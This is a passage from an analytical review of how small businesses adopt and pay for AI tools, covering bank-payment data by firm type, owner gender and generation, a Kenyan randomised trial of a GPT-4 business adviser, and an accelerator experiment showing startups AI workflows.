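All seven groups seem to have crossed 10% within about seven months of each other, though the dates are rough and the last one falls just after the data end. The 2019 firms took 77 months mainly because small businesses had little AI to buy until late 2022, when the groups all started buying at about the same time. The older groups may also look slower than they were. If the researchers kept closed firms in each group's total, every firm that closed before cheap chatbots arrived counts as a non-adopter. That would help explain why the groups were only reaching 10% when the rate for all firms was 17.7%.

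New firms seem slightly more likely to pay for AI. In Intuit's American data, 9% of businesses up to ten years old paid for it, compared with 6% of older ones. Intuit attributes the gap to older firms' entrenched systems. A lack of history doesn't seem to keep new businesses from buying the tools.

### Employers and nonemployers

The gap between firms with and without staff is wider.

| | January 2023 | December 2025 | Growth |
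|---|---|---|---|
| Employer firms | 9.6% | 26.1% | 2.7 times |
| Nonemployer firms | 4.0% | 15.3% | 3.8 times |
| Point gap | 5.6 | 10.8 | |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 1.7 | |

The gap between employers and nonemployers nearly doubled in percentage points but shrank as a ratio, because nonemployers started from a lower rate and grew proportionally faster. Wheat and colleagues emphasise the percentage-point change and describe the gap as widening.

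The ratio and the percentage-point gap between employers' and nonemployers' adoption rates both change in fairly predictable ways as a technology spreads. When hardly anyone has it, a small head start produces a large ratio. If nearly everyone ends up with it, the ratio falls towards 1, while the point gap grows for some years and then closes. A growing gap and a falling ratio are therefore expected partway through, whether or not nonemployers eventually catch up. The time lag is harder to misread. If the employers' rate had risen in a straight line, it would have passed 15.3% in early 2024, about two years before the nonemployers' rate did. Adoption sped up in 2025, so employers probably reached 15.3% later and the true lag was shorter.

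Most of the paying firms have no employees. The overall rate of 17.7% implies that about 22% of the bank's firms were employers, so nonemployers would make up about two thirds of the paying firms despite their lower rate.

### People or money?

Employer firms tend to be bigger, so they could be ahead only because they have more money. To check, the researchers split both groups at $250,000 of annual revenue. The figure below for higher-revenue employers is calculated from the 2.2-point gap they report between higher- and lower-revenue employers.

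| December 2025 | Employers | Nonemployers | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue up to $250,000 | 27.6% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Revenue above $250,000 | 25.4% | 19.0% | 22.5% |

Businesses with employees but low revenue were more likely to pay for AI than those with high revenue but no employees (27.6% vs. 19.0%). Wheat and colleagues conclude that having people to set up and learn the tools may matter more than having money.

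The last column seems to contradict this, since firms with higher revenue adopt more overall. That is mostly because more of them have staff, and firms with staff adopt more at any revenue level. The rates imply that about 55% of the higher-revenue firms have staff, compared with about 6% of the lower-revenue ones. If 55% of the lower-revenue firms had staff too, their adoption rate would be about 21.6%, and the 7.4-point difference between the rows would shrink to about 1 point. If instead only about 6% of the higher-revenue firms had staff, the difference would still be about 4 points. Revenue therefore matters somewhat, mainly among firms without staff.

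The "people" reading is also open to doubt. The researchers count a firm as an employer if it had at least six months of payroll in the past year or total expenses above $500,000, so a one-person import business with large bills can count as having staff. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much money a firm has. A software start-up that pays three engineers with investors' money has staff, plenty of cash and almost no sales, and it is the kind of firm that buys AI tools. If many low-revenue employers are like this, their 27.6% partly reflects money as well as staff.

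Headcount could explain some of the rest, and it also inflates large firms' lead in the Census survey. If each of two people has a 15.3% chance of buying a subscription, the chance that at least one of them does is 28%, higher than the rate for employer firms. But headcount can't explain everything, because in Intuit's records of American firms with staff, the smallest and the largest were both slightly more likely to pay than those in between, even after Intuit's economists allowed for industry and business age.

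### Owners who see no use for it

The Association for Enterprise Opportunity's *The Main Street AI Paradox* uses a nationally representative 2025 survey of American business owners with fewer than ten employees. Among firms with staff, 20% used generative AI, up from 9.5% a year earlier. The rate was 8.4% among solo operators, who run 83.7% of American businesses.

Solo operators were no more likely than employers to say that they lacked technical skills, struggled to keep up with technology or had little interest in AI. But 32% of them said AI did not apply to their business, compared with 21% of employers. This weakens the idea that solo owners are held back mainly by a lack of know-how, although an owner who has never had time to try a chatbot may also be the least able to judge whether it is relevant.

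The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) found a similar result among firms with employees. Of the 33% that had no plans to use AI, more than half said it was not applicable to their business and 30% preferred not to use it. The San Francisco Fed's *Small Business and AI* (2026), a talk on the same annual survey, quotes one owner as saying, "No, we make cheeseburgers." Other restaurants in the survey used AI to design their menus.

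In the bank data, the share of firms paying for AI varies much more by industry than between employers and nonemployers. In December 2025, 39.3% of information firms and 30.3% of professional services firms had paid for AI, compared with 8.9% in construction and 5.4% in transport and warehousing. A haulier spends the day driving, and a chatbot can't help much with that. In Intuit's data, 38% of American firms aiming for fast growth paid for AI, compared with 16% of those aiming for stability. Firms with ambitious owners would probably have grown faster anyway, so comparing the growth of firms that do and don't pay for AI could overstate its effect.

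The strongest predictor of AI use in the association's analysis was whether a business had a website or social media page. Of the businesses with one, 19.3% used AI, compared with 2.8% of those without. The association recommends helping owners get online as a first step towards AI. That may work, but a website may be a sign that the owner already has work for AI to do, since a shop that sells online has product descriptions and photographs to produce every week.

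The survey's 8.4% for solo operators is lower than the 15.3% of nonemployers who had paid for AI in the bank's records, even though using a free tool is easier than paying for one. The bank counts any payment since 2019, including those for older marketing tools, and excludes nearly dormant firms, while the survey asked about generative AI. In both sources, firms with staff are well ahead.

Solo owners who do use AI seem to benefit a lot from it. In the association's survey, 92% reported a positive effect on the business, though owners who tried AI and found it useless had probably stopped using it and so were not asked. In the San Francisco Fed's results, nonemployers were more likely than employers to call AI very important to their core product or service, and more likely to say it had cut their spending on outside services. A solo designer who no longer pays for a copywriter is an example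 of the levelling argument. The Fed survey used a convenience sample of owners who chose to answer, so its comparisons between groups are more reliable than its absolute figures.

### Gender and generation

JPMorganChase Institute's *The AI adoption gap* (2026), a second report based on the same bank records, uses the people authorised to sign on each account as a stand-in for the firm's owners. It sorts firms into generations by the age of the youngest owner.

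| Adoption rate | First group | Second group | Point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 2019 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.3 | 1.18 |
| Men and women, end of 2025 | 19.7% | 17.2% | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Millennials and Baby Boomers, 2019 | 2.8% | about 0.8% | 2.0 | about 3.5 |
| Millennials and Baby Boomers, end of 2025 | 22.1% | 10.3% | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| Generation Z men and women, 2025 | 20.0% | 13.9% | 6.1 | 1.4 |
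| Baby Boomer men and women, 2025 | 10.4% | 9.9% | 0.5 | 1.05 |

Like the employer gap, the gender and generation gaps grew in percentage points but shrank as ratios. The gender ratio rose to 1.28 in 2023 before it fell.

Part of the gender gap comes from staffing. In January 2025, 23.5% of male-owned firms had employees, compared with 17% of female-owned ones. Multiplying that 6.5-point difference by the 10.8-point adoption gap between employers and nonemployers gives 0.7 points, a little over a quarter of the 2.5-point gender gap. The mix of industries doesn't explain the rest and may even hide some of it. Male-owned firms' adoption rate was 1.21 times that of female-owned firms in information, 1.36 times in health care and 1.73 times in restaurants and bars. The ratio exceeds the overall 1.14 in most industries with reported figures, which suggests that women own relatively more firms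 in industries where adoption is high.

Other sources show little or no gender gap. Intuit found that 18% of American firms led by men and 17% of those led by women paid for AI. The Association for Enterprise Opportunity found similar rates, and the San Francisco Fed found that women used AI slightly more than men among solo owners. The Fed's sample is by far the largest, but it could assign a gender to only 52% of its firms, because many had no clear majority of men or women among their owners. Overall, the evidence supports at most a small gap.

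The 6.1-point gap among Generation Z owners, born from 1997 onwards, is harder to dismiss, and it worries the researchers most. They describe it as widening, but the breakdown by age and gender covers only 2025, so it can't show whether the gap is growing or how long it has existed.

The age gap is much better supported. In Intuit's data, 28% of American firms led by someone aged 18 to 34 paid for AI, compared with 13% of those led by someone aged 55 to 64. The ratio between Millennials and Baby Boomers in the bank's data was about the same. The rate was also higher among more educated leaders, at 24% for those with a higher degree and 13% for those without a bachelor's degree. This fits the argument that AI widens gaps because people with more skill take up new tools sooner. Results by ethnicity conflict. In the association's survey, Latino owners of very small firms used AI at more than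 twice the rate of white owners (24.8% against 10.3%), even after adjustment for education, income and industry, but in the Fed survey white owners of firms with staff were ahead.

### How much they spend

Firms now spend much less when they first adopt AI. Those that adopted in 2019 or 2021 typically started at about $50 a month, while those that adopted in 2024 started at $20. Companies such as OpenAI introduced new, cheaper products, and Wheat and colleagues note that suppliers did not necessarily cut prices on existing ones.

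Small businesses that adopted AI later spend less on it, but it is too early to say that they will stay behind. By 2025, median monthly spending had reached about $90 among 2019 adopters and $29 among 2024 adopters. The researchers see two tiers of adopter and call the 2024 group's path much flatter, but their figures don't support that description. The 2024 adopters' spending rose from $20 to $29, or 45%, in about a year, while the 2021 adopters took four years to raise theirs by about half. The 2024 group's increase of $9 in a year also exceeds the 2019 group's average of about $7 a year.

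Because so many newcomers arrived at the bottom, the typical bill fell.

| Monthly AI spending | Share of paying firms, 2019 | Share of paying firms, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $40 | 38% | 63% |
| $41 to $150 | 40% | 22% |
| More than $150 | 22% | 16% |

The median payer spent about $80 a month in 2022 and $30 in 2025. Adoption grew about tenfold between 2019 and 2025. If the number of paying firms grew at a similar rate, about seven times as many firms spent over $150 in 2025 as in 2019, even though they made up a smaller share of payers. The share of payers buying only one AI service fell from 89% in 2019 to 72% in 2025, when 9% bought three or more.

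ChatGPT subscription prices vary widely in late 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* lists Go at $8 a month in the United States, and its *What is ChatGPT Plus* lists the standard paid plan at $20. When Go arrived in the United States, the most expensive plan for individuals was $200. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists plans at $100, $200 and $500. The more expensive plans allow more use of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and customers who use up their allowance can buy credits to continue.

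Large organisations can pay for agents purely by use. OpenAI charges these customers by the token, a small chunk of text, and the rates differ enormously between models. Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 while it reworks a shop's online catalogue. With GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, the job costs $25. With GPT-6 Sol it costs $5, and with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model, 25 cents. If the agent did this every working day, the monthly bill would be about $500 with Astra and $5 with Luna. (Text that the agent rereads is cheaper, so real bills can be lower.)

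Cost could limit how intensively a small firm uses AI, though it hardly limits whether the firm uses it at all. A $20-a-month plan takes less than half a percent of revenue for a sole trader who takes in $50,000 a year. A $500-a-month plan costs $6,000 a year, which is 12% of the sole trader's revenue but 0.06% for a company with $10 million. If the best results come from running the best models all day, the larger company has an advantage over a sole trader on the $20 plan.

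Few small firms are near that limit at the moment. Most of the Chase firms that paid for AI by card in July 2026 spent $50 or less that month. In Intuit's January 2026 survey, about one in five American firms cited cost as a reason for holding back, ranking it fourth behind privacy and security (36%), not knowing what AI can do (28%) and fear of errors or bias (26%). Prices for a given level of ability are also falling. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The payment studies don't break down AI spending by firm revenue, so they don't show whether small firms spend little because they can't afford more or because they have no use for more.

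## An AI business adviser for 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs

In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave an AI adviser to about half of 640 Kenyan business owners and tracked what all 640 earned. They chose the recipients by lottery because owners who pay for AI differ from owners who don't, so comparing those two groups would not show whether AI makes a small business more profitable. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on earnings. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly earned nearly 10% less than similar owners without it, and owners who had been doing well may have earned over 15% more. The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, appeared in *Management Science*.

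### Owners, adviser and guides

The team worked with the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, and began advertising on Facebook in May 2023. The advertisement invited business owners to a paid survey and did not mention AI or training. This made it less likely that AI enthusiasts would be overrepresented, or that owners who lost the lottery would seek out a chatbot themselves. Applicants then had to complete three surveys by August, pass attention checks and confirm that they ran a business. The team paid them up to 200 shillings (a little over a dollar) in phone credit per survey. These requirements screened out likely dropouts before the lottery, when losing them could not harm the study. Of the 640 owners who qualified, 622 completed every follow-up survey.

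The typical participant was 26, held a college degree and had been in business for a year. About two thirds were men. The most common businesses were food (27%), clothing (21%) and farming (19%). Monthly profit averaged about 19,550 shillings (roughly $120) and ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the group to $340 near the top, so even the more profitable businesses were very small.

The researchers grouped owners by gender and past performance and drew lots within each group, so that the two halves of the experiment started out alike. The draw gave 322 owners an adviser on WhatsApp, which nearly everyone in Kenya uses. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The researchers spent several months writing its standing instructions and tried them out with Kenyan owners. The instructions told the model to act as a mentor to entrepreneurs with limited resources, to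 answer each question with three to five easy strategies and to avoid costly or high-tech solutions. Owners could type a number to read more about a strategy. In reply to a question about raising money, the adviser would suggest family, friends or a *chama*, an informal cooperative, whereas the model might have suggested venture capital without these instructions.

Owners also got a short introduction that warned them the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to describe their situation in detail. For example, a farmer would do better to mention a two-acre sugarcane plot and a drought than to just ask how to make more money.

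The other 318 owners got links to free business guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo. Both groups received help and regular reminders to use it, so they had a similar motive to please the researchers by reporting good results. The team expected the guides themselves to do nothing, partly because of earlier Kenyan evidence from *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Mehmood, 2024), which tested business training by text message on 4,700 owners. The team seems to have been right, since almost no owners mentioned a guide when they later described changes to their businesses.

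After the lottery, the researchers surveyed everyone four times from early September to early November. Each time, they asked for revenue and profit over the past week and the past month, and owners whose businesses had closed entered zero. The researchers converted each of the four answers to a score by subtracting the control group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Monthly profit in the control group averaged 25,699 shillings with a standard deviation of 27,924, so an owner who made 39,661 scored 0.5. They combined the four scores into one index because any single answer from a small business is noisy. They then compared the two groups, adjusting for each owner's earnings before the lottery.

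### What happened to earnings

The monthly averages barely separate the two groups.

| Shillings per month | AI adviser | Guides |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit before | 19,010 | 20,097 |
| Average profit after | 25,987 | 25,699 |
| Average revenue before | 41,134 | 40,781 |
| Average revenue after | 54,832 | 51,392 |
| Standard deviation of profit before | 23,807 | 23,021 |
| Standard deviation of profit after | 34,083 | 27,924 |

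Average profit rose by more than a quarter in both groups, so the weaker owners' income may not have fallen. Their 10% loss is relative to similar owners who had the guides.

The last two rows fit the idea that the adviser widened the differences between businesses. The standard deviation of profit grew by 43% among owners with the adviser and by 21% among the rest. But a few very successful businesses can change this measure a lot, even though the researchers capped the most extreme values.

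For the direct test, the team split the owners at the median of past performance and estimated the adviser's effect in each half, as they had committed to doing in advance. The effects and intervals below come from the February 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues, and the p-values come from the appendix to the published paper. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the adviser had no effect.

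| Group | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Difference between halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The published abstract is slightly more cautious about the last row and puts the difference at over 0.20.

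The loss among weaker owners is about half the size of the gain among stronger ones, but the evidence for it is better. Weak businesses all earned fairly little, so a small change stands out. The incomes of stronger businesses varied much more, so their gain of 0.19 could still be luck. There is better evidence that AI helped strong owners more than weak ones than that it helped strong owners at all.

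Running four tests gives four chances of a false positive. The February 2024 draft did not adjust for this, and people still repeat that criticism, but the published paper does. It uses a standard method that multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by two and the third by four thirds. The stronger half's p-value rises from 0.07 to 0.09, and the other two results stay below the usual threshold of 0.05.

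The draft's estimate is an average rise in revenue and profit of 3.2% to 4.4%. The experiment, with 640 volatile businesses, was too small to distinguish this from zero, so the null result is only weak evidence that the adviser had no average effect. In-person training programmes for small businesses raise profits by about 10% on average, so the adviser might have delivered a third of their benefit. It cost a few dollars per owner, compared with hundreds for most training programmes.

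Those training programmes might have produced the same split. According to Otis and colleagues, most studies of human training have not reported whether strong and weak businesses gained equally. General business advice may harm weaker owners whether it comes from a person or an AI.

### From harder questions to worse choices

In the 2024 draft, the researchers attributed the weaker owners' losses to the questions they asked. The weaker and stronger halves wrote to the adviser about equally often, and their questions were of similar length and quality. To measure difficulty, the researchers used word embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers that a computer can compare. They scored each question by whether it was closer to one describing a business in serious trouble or one describing a business with few problems. A question about a shoe shop facing bankruptcy scored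 near the top, and one from an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion scored near the bottom.

By this measure, weaker owners asked harder questions, and the draft argued that a chatbot couldn't do much for a shop without customers or a farm without rain. Owners who acted on its advice anyway would have wasted money. But the evidence was weak, with a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between the weaker and stronger halves and a p-value of 0.10. The p-value fell below 0.05 when the researchers counted every message separately.

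The published paper drops this explanation. Weaker and stronger owners asked most often about the same three subjects: ideas for new businesses, managing money and farming. The adviser's answers to the two groups also covered similar topics and were about equally long, at 168 words for weaker owners and 166 for stronger ones. Otis and colleagues now think the difference lies in which suggestions the owners carried out.

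The researchers first had to show that the advice influenced the owners. The adviser's only information about an owner was what the owner had typed, so two owners who asked much the same thing but got different answers can be fairly compared. A word that appeared in neither an owner's questions nor the adviser's answers had a 0.17% chance of appearing in the owner's later description of changes to the business. If the word had appeared in the answers, the chance rose by 2.8 percentage points. Counting words this way treats "price" and "discount" as unrelated, so the researchers preferred a method based on embeddings and used the count as a check.

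Among weaker owners, those with the adviser were more likely to report discounts, special offers or advertising. Among stronger owners, the adviser made no clear difference to these tactics, but it made their descriptions of their changes more specific. Stronger owners with the adviser used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "detergent", "headphones" and "rabbit", than those with the guides, and were about ten percentage points more likely to mention the AI.

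*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' 2026 article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. According to the article, weaker owners instead followed generic suggestions to lower prices and buy advertising, which cut margins without bringing in enough business.

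A discount can badly hurt a small trader. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, it makes 20. A 10% discount halves that to 10, so the shop has to sell twice as many to make the same profit.

Two complete conversations in the appendix show how entrepreneurs judged the adviser's suggestions. A milk seller from the weaker half asked what to sell alongside milk and chose cheese and yoghurt from the adviser's list. The seller couldn't find a reliable supplier, customers disliked the new products, and the seller came back to ask for more ideas. The owner of a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, from the stronger half, objected that unusual dishes would cost more and that customers there had little money. When the adviser recommended collecting feedback, the owner replied that passengers in transit were a poor guide to what regular customers wanted. The owner tried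 one special menu, found the returns fair and then hesitated to change the rest.

### Was it judgment?

The explanation based on owners' judgment is plausible, but the data support it less firmly than they support the split in earnings. Before the experiment, the team chose seven areas in which they thought the adviser might have an effect, including management practices, time management and innovation. Surveys on all seven showed no consistent pattern. The researchers analyzed the conversations only afterwards and have now drawn two different explanations from them. They also inferred the owners' judgment from the changes owners made and never tested it directly.

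The figures on discounts complicate the story further. These shares allow for how much each owner wrote.

| Owners reporting discounts, offers or advertising | Guides | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

Among owners without the adviser, the stronger half used discounts and advertising more than the weaker half. The adviser raised the weaker owners' use of these tactics to about the level of the stronger ones, but the weaker owners still lost money. So the tactics can't be bad for every business. Perhaps strong owners know when a discount will be profitable, which would fit the judgment explanation. Or perhaps their margins can absorb one, which would have more to do with money than with judgment.

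The measure is also crude. The researchers searched the descriptions for fragments such as "free", "offer", "reduc" and "adver", so an owner who wrote about reducing debts would be counted as offering discounts. Because the researchers didn't randomise the discounts themselves, the experiment can't show that they caused the losses.

Money could explain the stronger owners' choices too. Gaming accessories and new stock cost something up front, while a price cut needs no savings. An owner without savings might see that the tailored idea is better and still cut prices. In its summary of the research, the Harvard Business School AI Institute notes that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. A future trial could separate the two explanations by giving some owners the adviser and a small grant, and others the adviser alone. If the grant removed the losses, lack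 of money would be the better explanation.

David Holtz, one of the five researchers, told Columbia Business School, where he teaches, that owners need expertise "as a complement to AI access", and that human coaches may help to fill the gap. He also thinks the experiment is "just a few tweaks away" from something that would help the great majority of people, but the study did not test any of those tweaks.

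### How far the result travels

The team registered the median split before seeing the results, so they didn't go searching for a subgroup that happened to show an effect. They also registered splits by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, and neither mattered. But a median split groups an owner just below the line with the poorest and an owner just above it with the richest, although the two may be nearly identical. Each half had about 160 owners in the treatment group and 160 in the control group, too few to show where harm turns into benefit.

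The earnings figures are self-reported. Many small traders keep no books, and an owner who starts tracking expenses may report a lower profit without earning any less. That seems unlikely to explain the split between stronger and weaker owners, since the adviser had no clear effect on record-keeping or other management practices. The placebo guides also help guard against biased reporting, but owners who had spent weeks chatting with a mentor may have felt more obliged to report good news than owners who had ignored a set of links. This would have inflated the stronger owners' gains and hidden part of the weaker owners' losses.

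The follow-up lasted only about two months. A shop that cuts its prices loses margin at once, while new regular customers arrive slowly, if they come. The results may therefore reflect the full cost of the weaker owners' choices but only part of the benefit. With more time, owners might also have learned which advice to ignore.

The estimates measure the effect of being offered the adviser, and roughly one in eight owners with access never sent it a message. Both the gains and the losses were probably somewhat larger among those who used it. It is less clear how many owners were already using a chatbot. In the appendix, 36% of owners reported using ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment. The researchers' article for managers says 80% had never used any generative AI, and the two figures can't both describe the same people. If the appendix is right, many owners in the control group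 already had a chatbot to consult, and the experiment measured what a tailored adviser added to it.

The adviser was simple and ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. It was instructed to learn about the business before giving advice, but in the two published conversations it usually went straight to a numbered list. It could not see an owner's accounts or prices. A current model that checked an owner's margins before suggesting a discount might do much less harm. The researchers' claim that AI handles open-ended business problems poorly on its own also relies on an old model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost money running a small vending business at Anthropic's office.

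Whether better models would close the gap between strong and weak owners depends on why it opened. If it opened because the AI gave both good and bad suggestions, the owner's judgment would matter less with a model that made fewer bad ones. If weaker owners couldn't afford to act on the good suggestions, better advice wouldn't help them grow, though it might stop their losses.

The result is limited evidence about how small firms fare against large ones, because "strong" here means an above-median income among young owners of microbusinesses. Nine in ten participants had at least started college, and all of them could be reached through Facebook. Past income also reflects several things, including skill, savings, a good location and luck. For a business that has existed for a year, a few good months may be mostly luck. The experiment is evidence for a rich-get-richer pattern among small businesses,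 with "rich" defined by earlier sales and profits.

Few competing businesses in Kenya had such a tool in 2023, and the participants were spread across the country, so they were unlikely to be taking customers from one another. The researchers think the results could change if AI became common, because competition might eliminate the gains or good practices might spread to owners who never used the tool.

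### Why office studies found the opposite

Among the American support agents, the least skilled gained most. Otis and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the quality of the advice varies. Most replies suggested to a support agent are usable, so an agent who accepts them without much thought still does well. A business owner who asks how to earn more gets a list in which one item may raise profit by 10% and another may lower it by as much. The owner has to choose which to follow, then act on it with whatever money and time the business has.

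The experiment by Cruces and colleagues, in which AI shrank the gap between more and less educated adults, fits this reading. Its participants also faced a business problem, but they only had to write an answer, without having to test it in a real business. Chatbots are good at writing sound answers, and the less educated participants could carry most of that quality into their own.

The distinction between narrow and open tasks doesn't explain everything. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers. An AI chatbot took over routine work and filtered out uninterested customers, which made the operation more efficient. Although telephone sales is a narrow task, the low-skilled agents became slower because AI had taken over the easy part of the job and left them with the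 difficult customers. The weakest workers seem to gain when AI does the hard part for them, as it did for the support agents.

### Newer trials

Other researchers have begun testing various AI tools for entrepreneurs in several countries. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), researchers at four sites randomly chose students to practise with an AI tool called Vantage, then scored their business plans. The 36 who practised averaged 67.6%, and the 16 who didn't averaged 60.5%. The p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold, and the comparison left out a fifth randomised site that had no scores. A better plan also may not lead to a better business.

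Trials with working owners are closer to the Kenyan experiment. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in Kampala that gives half of a group of entrepreneurs a customised chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT. The chatbot focuses on understanding customers and stimulating demand, which is narrower than general business mentoring. If the breadth of the advice caused the harm in Kenya, weaker owners in Kampala should do better than weaker owners did in Kenya.

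In Tanzania, Innovations for Poverty Action is working with 1,200 owners to evaluate voice-based training and a chatbot that owners can talk to in local languages. Voice matters because the Kenyan adviser required fluent reading and writing, which excludes some of the poorest traders. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026), a Tanzanian trial of similar tools listed in the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials, runs until the end of December 2026.

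Two more trials in the registry address what weaker owners need. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025), designed by researchers at the Universidad de los Andes in Chile and KU Leuven in Belgium, tests a short online course that combines generative AI with basic practices such as marketing and managing stock. If weaker owners lack judgment, such a course could teach them some of it. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* tests AI tools on unregistered businesses. Besides sales and profit, the researchers will measure how many kinds of technology each firm uses and how heavily it relies on the main one. These measures should help show whether the firms that gain are those that use the tools most or those that were better run to begin with.

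## Showing 515 startups where to use AI

In British and American surveys, many of the owners who didn't use AI said they saw no use for it in their business. Even founders who have AI tools and know how to use them seem to miss many of the places where AI would help. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) showed a random half of 515 startups how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Within about ten weeks, that half had 1.9 times the revenue of the rest, though the largest gains went to a small number of very successful firms.

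### The same tools, different examples

The experiment began in September 2025 in the AI Founder Sprint, an online accelerator run by the business school INSEAD. An accelerator is a short programme that gives young companies training, contacts and a chance to pitch to investors. The startups came from several continents and had a median team of four people. According to *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*, Buteau's summary of the paper, 52.6% had already launched a product, 55.3% had customers and about a third had revenue.

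Every startup received about $25,000 in credits and software from suppliers including Google Cloud, OpenAI and Nvidia, and could attend a weekly three-hour technical session on rapid prototyping, coding with AI and building agents. The two groups differed in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group studied general entrepreneurship, such as how to describe an ideal customer or test an idea cheaply. The 255 in the treatment group studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI, with diagrams of the process before and after. *Redesigning Workflows for AI* (Nielsen, 2026) describes four of these cases.

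| Company | Usual way of working | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma (presentation software) | A manager, a designer, an engineer and a tester pass each feature along | AI spots patterns in how customers use the product and drafts new versions, so one manager can keep releasing features |
| Ryz Labs (prototypes) | Choose one technical design and spend months building it | Build the same idea in three ways at once, show users the best one and rebuild it during the call |
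| FazeShift (collecting payments) | Clerks copy data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites in an eight-step process | AI runs the whole sequence and people handle only the exceptions |
| Ranger (software testing) | Raise money, build a product, then sell it | Sell testing by hand from the first day, automate the routine parts and put off raising money |

The researchers use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in a firm's work. Most people start with the task in front of them, so they use a chatbot to draft emails or answer customers. That seldom changes how much the whole firm gets done, because each step depends on the others. In Nielsen's example, a process has ten equally long steps, and using AI to double the speed of one step cuts the total time by 5%. To save much more, an owner has to look beyond the nearest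 task and remove whole steps or the waiting between them.

Kim and colleagues gave both groups of startups AI tools and technical training, so neither the tools nor the training can explain why one group did better. Comparing startups with and without AI would not have separated the benefits of having the tools, being able to operate them and knowing where to apply them. The researchers randomly assigned startups within groups from the same continent with similar early progress and AI use, and they checked attendance records to keep control founders out of the AI workshops.

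Buteau concludes that access to AI is not the bottleneck, but the experiment can't show that because every startup had both the tools and the training. Nobody knows how much worse a startup without them would have done. The workshops also gave founders encouragement as well as information. According to the researchers' registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), they "explicitly encourage" founders to apply AI across the firm. The treated founders could also attend talks by people who had built companies this way. Some of the effect may come from encouragement and ambition, which are harder to provide through written guidance.

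### What changed in ten weeks

Kim and colleagues registered the outcomes they would measure on the day the programme began, which limited their ability to pick favourable ones later. Primary outcomes are the main tests of an experiment, and secondary outcomes provide supporting evidence.

| Outcome | Treated startups compared with control | Status in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct uses of AI | 8.8 against 6.1, or 44% more | Primary |
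| Having paying customers | 11 points, or 18%, more likely | Part of a primary index |
| Product launched | 4.7 points more likely | Part of a primary index |
| Tasks completed | 12% more | Secondary |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much | Secondary |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5%, or $220,000, less | Secondary |
| Demand for labour | No change | Secondary |

The third primary outcome was whether each startup still existed six months after the programme. The paper came out in March 2026, too early to report that result.

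Founders reported their AI uses in a weekly form. Two reviewers checked that each entry was a real use and not a repeat of an earlier one, and a third settled disagreements. Even with these checks, founders who spent an hour a week hearing about AI uses may still have become better at noticing and listing their own. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts, and the extra uses were mainly in product development and strategy. The blogger thinkingaides, in *The Mapping Problem*, objects that the strategy category combines AI features that a startup sells with AI that it uses for planning.

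The extra tasks were internal, such as building the product or a financial model. Meetings with customers and investors did not increase. Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26%. This is the headline result expressed per use, since 26% compounded over the 2.7 extra uses multiplies revenue by about 1.9. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding uses. If they also helped founders choose better uses, a founder who just adds one more AI tool shouldn't expect a 26% increase.

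More startups seem to have had "paying customers" than had revenue. If 11 points equals 18%, then about 61% of the control group and 72% of the treated group had paying customers. But a chart that thinkingaides cites puts the share of startups with revenue at 48.1% in the control group and 46.6% in the treated group. The registered question asked only whether a venture had customers, so some may have been trial users or may not have paid yet.

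If those revenue shares describe the end of the programme, as their level suggests, the workshops did not increase the number of startups with revenue, but startups that had revenue earned about twice as much.

The fall in demand for capital is a fall in how much money founders said they wanted to raise. The drop was $220,000, or 39.5%, which implies that control founders wanted about $557,000 on average and treated founders about $337,000. This supports the levelling argument that AI makes founders less dependent on investors. But founders learned from the Ranger case that they could put off raising money, so some may have changed their plans because of the lesson, before AI had saved them anything.

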